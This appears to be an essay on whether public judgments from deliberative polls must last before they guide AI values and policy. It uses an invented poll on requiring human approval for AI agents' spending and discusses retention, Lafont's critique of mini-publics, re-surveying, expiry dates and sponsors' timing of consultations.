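Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to match polls, because a chatbot might sometimes inform people better than a poll does. They warn that polls can go out of date, especially on AI. They left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. Newer polls would solve that problem, but attitudes could still revert after persuasion or deliberation. To find out whether chatbots and deliberation have similar lasting effects, researchers would have to survey chatbot users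 and people who deliberated again after the same interval, with a control group for each.

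## Must a public judgment last before it can guide AI values and policy?

A public judgment can justify a decision that people can soon revise, even if the judgment doesn't last. But if a judgment will shape an AI system for years, someone needs to check that people still hold it or give them a way to withdraw it. Political theorists disagree about how much it matters that a judgment lasts, largely because some want public input to show what people would choose if they were well informed, while others want it to produce rules that the people living under them accept.

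Suppose 500 people take part in a deliberative poll on whether AI agents should need a person's approval before they spend money. Support for this limit is 45% before the event (T1), 62% right after it (T2) and 50% ten months later (T3), while support in a control group of 500 stays at 45%. Only 5 points of the 17-point gain remain, so retention is 29%. Even those 5 points could be due to chance, because the comparison with the control group at T3 has a margin of error of about 6 points if people's first and later answers correlate at 0.5.

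### A recommendation made while the arguments are fresh

Fishkin and colleagues, who ran America in One Room, would count the 62%. They write that for a public consultation, "it would not matter crucially if the results revert back" months later, because the aim is to learn what a small version of the public thinks just after weighing the competing arguments. They consider reversion normal and do not think it undermines the recommendation, since they expect people to forget some of what they heard, return to their usual friends and media, and meet new and perhaps one-sided information.

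Similarly, a jury's verdict stands even if the jurors cannot remember the testimony a year later, because the court wanted their judgment when they knew the evidence best. But a court can reopen a case when new evidence appears. If participants turned against the limit because they learned something new about agents, there would be less reason to keep following their first answer.

The T3 survey also does not show what an informed public would think ten months later. Participants went home to people who had not deliberated. If the whole country had deliberated, participants' friends would have known the arguments too, and fewer participants might have returned to their earlier views.

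This defense works best for decisions made soon after the event. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that even if people broadly agreed today, AI's capabilities and society's norms would change, so developers may need to ask the public again periodically. For example, a panel that approved a limit on today's agents has not considered the agents that will exist in three years.

Fishkin and colleagues concede that reversion is a problem for the larger hope of a society whose citizens routinely deliberate. A weekend's effect on policy views does little for self-government if it disappears before the next election. They are more encouraged by participants' lasting civic engagement, which PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) also reports.

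### Can a judgment belong to people who have dropped it?

On the stability view, nobody can attribute a judgment to people who no longer hold it, especially when a developer has built it into a system they will use for years. The pollster Daniel Yankelovich supplied much of the case for waiting until opinions settle. His *How Public Opinion Really Works* (1992) describes seven stages, from first awareness of a problem, through wishful thinking and weighing choices, to a judgment that people accept emotionally as well as intellectually. By then their views are stable and they accept the drawbacks. Reaching this stage on a complex issue takes at least ten years.

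Politicians who act too early can misread the public. In 1988, the US Congress capped what older Americans would pay for catastrophic hospital care, after polls found that 69% of them were deeply concerned about such care and supported a program to address it. Congress wrongly assumed that they would also accept higher premiums, and it repealed the law a year and a half later. In the 1990s, support for Bill Clinton's health care plan averaged 71% across 17 polls, but it fell to 34% when interviewers pressed people and they began to see the costs and inconveniences, according to *Yankelovich Offers Perspectives On 14 Years Of Practice* (Yankelovich, 2004).

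But these cases are better evidence for making people face trade-offs than for waiting. Support for the Clinton plan collapsed as soon as people thought about the price, so a good deliberative poll could have found the weakness in a weekend. People can also hold an opinion for decades without ever facing its trade-offs. Yankelovich was later less strict about time, saying in 2004 that judgment sometimes forms in weeks and sometimes takes centuries. A ten-year wait from ChatGPT's release would end in November 2032, long after companies and governments have to make many of these decisions.

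Some AI researchers include people's later opinions in their definition of alignment. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a test called reflective endorsement, which a course of events passes if people, looking back, still support it and would not prefer a readily available alternative. The result depends on the date of the survey. Participants would be evenly split on the limit at T3 but might not be two years later, and the test does not specify which date to use. Used alone, the test would also pass a rule that people had come to accept only because a chatbot gradually talked them into it.

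A less demanding version of the stability view allows a public judgment to guide AI policy even if it may not last, provided people can withdraw it. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that democratic legitimacy depends partly on citizens being able to revoke their consent, and that the public therefore needs ways to raise problems collectively once an AI system is in use. Laws often outlast the majorities that supported them, and they remain legitimate partly because voters can replace the legislators who keep them. People who deliberated for an AI company usually have no comparable power over its chatbot, so the company has more reason to check whether they still agree.

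### The people who were not in the room

The philosopher Cristina Lafont's objection to mini-publics would apply even if their judgments lasted. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, Lafont (2017) writes that supporters claim both that the members of a mini-public represent the population and that deliberation turns their raw opinions into considered ones. She argues that deliberation makes the members less representative, because by the end of the event they no longer think like everyone else.

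In the invented case, 62% of participants support the limit at T2, compared with 45% of the control group. If every participant kept the new opinion, that 17-point gap would be permanent. Reversion narrows it to 5 points. This looks like a failure on the stability view, but it makes the participants more representative of the public again.

People outside the panel also cannot assume that they would have joined its majority, since 38% of the panel heard the same arguments and did not end up supporting the limit. An opponent of the limit who accepted the result because the panel resembled the public would be deferring to people who may have different values.

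Lafont also argues that only settled public opinion protects a policy from manipulation. The philosopher Philip Pettit imagined a politician who demands harsher punishment by exploiting a horrific crime committed by someone who had received a light sentence. Pettit would have a commission of experts and citizens control sentencing. Lafont replies that such a campaign could bring back the death penalty only where the public remained divided over it, and would fail in European countries where an overwhelming majority has rejected it. A panel that bypasses the public delays the formation of such a settled majority. By the same reasoning, a limit on AI agents that most people never came to support might not survive the first campaign against it.

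Defenders of mini-publics can answer that a government has to follow some opinion, and that the 45% comes largely from people who have barely considered the question. People outside the panel can also read its reasons and judge them for themselves, so they don't have to defer blindly. Lafont accepts much of this when a panel advises or informs, and objects mainly to giving it the power to decide. For new technologies such as gene editing, Lafont recommends using panels to identify the choices that matter enough for everyone to debate. AI agents seem a good candidate for this, but a company that writes a panel's answers directly into its chatbot's rules skips that debate.

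### Is there a public will to discover?

Christopher Achen, who once disputed Converse's claim that much of the public holds non-attitudes, is now one of the best-known skeptics of using public opinion to guide policy. Achen and Bartels (2016) argue in *Democracy for realists* that people vote mainly according to their social identities and party loyalties, and often adopt their party's opinions afterward. In a 1996 survey, most Republicans believed that the budget deficit had grown under Clinton, although it had shrunk by more than half. Moderately well-informed Republicans were less accurate than the least informed, because they knew enough to tell what their side would want to believe.

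On this account, the 62% reflects what people say during a weekend away from their usual groups, and the 50% reflects what they say after returning to them. Neither figure measures a settled public will. An opinion might also last only because a party kept repeating it, so high retention would not prove that people had judged the policy on its merits.

However, Achen and Bartels draw on evidence about elections and do not test mini-publics. In America in One Room, Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them, which is hard to explain if party loyalty alone determines opinion. Their later reversion fits the realist account better. The parties have taken fewer clear positions on AI regulation for voters to return to, so the account may apply less well there for now.

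Achen and Bartels want unions, civic groups and other organizations to represent ordinary people's interests more effectively. They prefer this to more direct popular control, but offer no detailed plan. Ahlstrom-Vij (2018), in *Is democracy an option for the realist?*, sees a deep tension between their evidence of public ignorance and the reforms they recommend. If people cannot judge policies, it is unclear how they would hold these organizations to account.

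### Why the 12 points disappeared

The four positions lead to different decisions about the limit on agents.

| What matters most | Figure that counts | Likely recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What people think right after deliberating | 62% | Adopt the limit |
| What people still think later | 50% | Treat the question as open and ask again before building the limit in |
| What the wider public accepts | 45% | Publish the panel's reasons and hold a public debate before making the limit binding |
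| How organized groups defend people's interests | None | Let consumer groups, unions and companies fight it out, and claim no public mandate |

People who favor the 62% figure and those who favor the 50% figure might agree if they knew why support had fallen. If participants had simply forgotten the arguments, T2 would be the better guide. Someone who works out that a mortgage is a bad deal and later forgets the sums has no new reason to think it a good one. Organizers could remind people of the arguments before asking again.

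If participants heard better reasons after the event, the T3 result should count. For example, banks might have started refunding mistaken purchases by AI agents, which would make the approval step less useful. A government that insisted on the 62% from T2 would be ignoring what participants had learned since then.

One-sided information is also a reason to rely on T2, though a weaker one. If participants had spent ten months seeing advertisements about how convenient agents are, with nothing about their errors, the 62% would better reflect an informed opinion. But the government would still face a divided public, and would need to answer the advertisements as well as adopt the limit. Officials would also be tempted to dismiss any unwelcome change of mind as propaganda, so they should not be the ones to decide which explanation is correct.

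People's choices alone cannot show why those choices changed. Keswani and colleagues make this point about their kidney study and suggest asking participants for their reasons. That helps, but many people do not notice that their opinions have changed. Boerstler and colleagues also raise the possibility that people's underlying preferences are stable and the method of asking about them is unreliable.

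An experiment at T3 could provide better evidence. Before the survey, organizers would give a random half of the participants a balanced reminder of the original arguments. If support in that half returned to about 62%, the likely cause of the decline would be forgetting or one-sided information, and either is a reason to rely on the T2 result. If support stayed near 50%, participants had probably gone along with the group at T2 or found better reasons since, and either is a reason to rely on the T3 result. With 250 people in each half and an adjustment for earlier answers, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 11 points between the halves, so it could detect a full recovery but would probably miss a partial one.

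### Asking again, and what it costs

The simplest safeguard is to survey the same people again and publish the T2 and T3 results together. At an assumed price of $20 per completed survey, following up 500 participants and 500 controls would cost $20,000, as much as paying 40 assembly members Snohomish County's rate of $500 each. America in One Room shows that such a follow-up is feasible. The main drawback is delay, which a company could avoid by adopting the limit provisionally after T2 and announcing a date to review it once the T3 results are in.

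Other designs update an AI by asking new people. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a system that models individual participants' preferences and uses a "jury" of these models to rank an AI's possible responses and vote on them. As values change, developers put a small, carefully chosen set of the original questions to new participants and reuse the most resource-intensive parts of the training. This would track changes in public opinion without repeating all the training, but it wouldn't show whether earlier participants had kept their views. If the new participants answered without deliberating, the update could also replace considered judgments with first impressions.

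*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), a paper on consent to data use, proposes convening a new assembly whenever technology or regulation changes. It recommends choosing new members, partly to keep the earlier assembly from influencing the result. It illustrates the proposal with imagined cases rather than a trial. AI changes so often that organizers would need a narrower trigger or a fixed schedule.

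A standing assembly could respond faster but would cost more. Four rounds a year on the Snohomish model would require $80,000 in payments to 40 members, plus the cost of staff, experts and venues. The longer members served, the less they would resemble the public, which would strengthen Lafont's objection. Replacing a third of them each year would limit this, but organizers would have to teach the subject to each new group.

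Durability would matter a great deal for the citizens' assembly that Landemore and Tang propose in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). They compare the race to build AI to a stag hunt, in which everyone gains by cooperating but each player gives up if they expect the others to. Companies and governments would slow down only if they trusted their rivals to do the same, so they need independent checks and a witness that all sides believe. They argue that an assembly representing humanity's diversity, independent of leading AI companies and national governments, could help. The assembly's judgment would do little to reassure a rival that expected members to change their minds within months. The idea has not yet been tried on that scale. In September 2026, Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to bring citizens' deliberation into international AI governance, was still designing a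 toolkit for community assemblies.

### Expiry dates and higher majorities

Expiry dates would force developers to reconsider a principle even if nobody complained. *Living constitutions* (2026) argues that an AI constitution fixed at training time will eventually misrepresent its society. A single settled text also misrepresents people who already disagree when it is written, so the paper proposes that each version preserve the disagreement for the next. For the limit on agents, a developer could record the 62%, the 50%, the opponents' reasons and a date on which the rule will lapse unless a new panel renews it.

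If a limit on AI agents' spending expired before the next panel met, a company that disliked the limit could escape it by delaying the panel. Keeping the limit in force until the panel meets would remove the incentive to delay. Asking new panels to renew the limit can also change the rule when public opinion hasn't changed. If true support is 50%, each new panel is about as likely to reject the limit as to renew it.

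Organizers could instead require a larger majority at T2, to leave room for reversion. If they can estimate retention, the support they need is

Required support at T2 = support at T1 + (support wanted at T3 − support at T1) ÷ retention

If 29% of the shift lasted, the limit on agents would need about 79% support at T2 to keep 55% at T3. If half lasted, it would need 65%. Nobody has reliable retention figures for attitudes toward AI, so any such threshold would be a guess.

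A high threshold also favors whatever rule already exists, as when the Snohomish assembly's proposal on jobs failed by one vote. It makes more sense to raise the threshold only for choices that are hard to undo. A heading in SayIt's *2026-08-29 Platform Originals* (2026), the transcript of an event with Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, calls for experimenting freely where a choice is reversible and strengthening tests, accountability and institutional constraints where it is not. A company can remove an approval step from an agent a week after adding it, but once it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, it cannot recall the copies. Publishing the weights should therefore require a larger majority than adding the approval step.

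### Asking everyone

Having the wider public ratify the limit would answer Lafont's objection most directly, but an immediate vote would probably reject it, since only 45% of the control group supports it. Lafont recognizes that if voters do not know the panel's reasons, their uninformed opinions cancel out whatever deliberation gained. Oregon's citizen panels on ballot measures offer a partial model for governments. An AI company could ask a random sample of users to vote after reading the panel's reasons, but because it has no electorate, this would be a second consultation rather than a public decision.

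Fishkin and Bruce Ackerman proposed a more ambitious solution in 2004, a Deliberation Day on which the whole country would deliberate shortly before a national election. Lafont thinks giving mini-publics power in connection with such a day could be highly desirable. People's views would also have less time to revert before they voted. But paying 100 million voters even $50 each would cost $5 billion, and the country could not hold a Deliberation Day for every rule on AI agents.

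### Who chooses the date?

A sponsor that wants a particular answer could hold a consultation when opinion is at a temporary peak. Suppose an AI agent empties thousands of bank accounts and support for the limit rises by 8 points everywhere. Support would go from 45% to 53% in the control group and from 45% to 70% among participants. Comparing the two groups would correctly put the effect of deliberation at 17 points, but the sponsor could still announce that 70% of informed citizens wanted the limit, a figure that includes the temporary 8-point rise.

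A company opposed to the limit could instead hold the event just after launching a popular agent, before its faults became known. Sponsors could also run several polls and publish only the one that suits them best. If support varied from month to month with a standard deviation of 4 points, reporting only the highest of four polls would raise the reported support by about 4 points on average. Nothing in the published accounts of company forums on AI suggests that a sponsor has done this, but sponsors often influence when a forum takes place.

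Requiring a T3 survey would reveal some temporary peaks in support, but it would also let sponsors choose which result to quote. Supporters of the limit would quote the 62% and opponents the 50%. An independent body could prevent this by announcing, before T1, when both surveys will take place and how each will affect the decision. It could also pick the event's date at random from a period of several months, and collect the money for T3 in advance so that a sponsor who liked the first result could not cancel the second survey.
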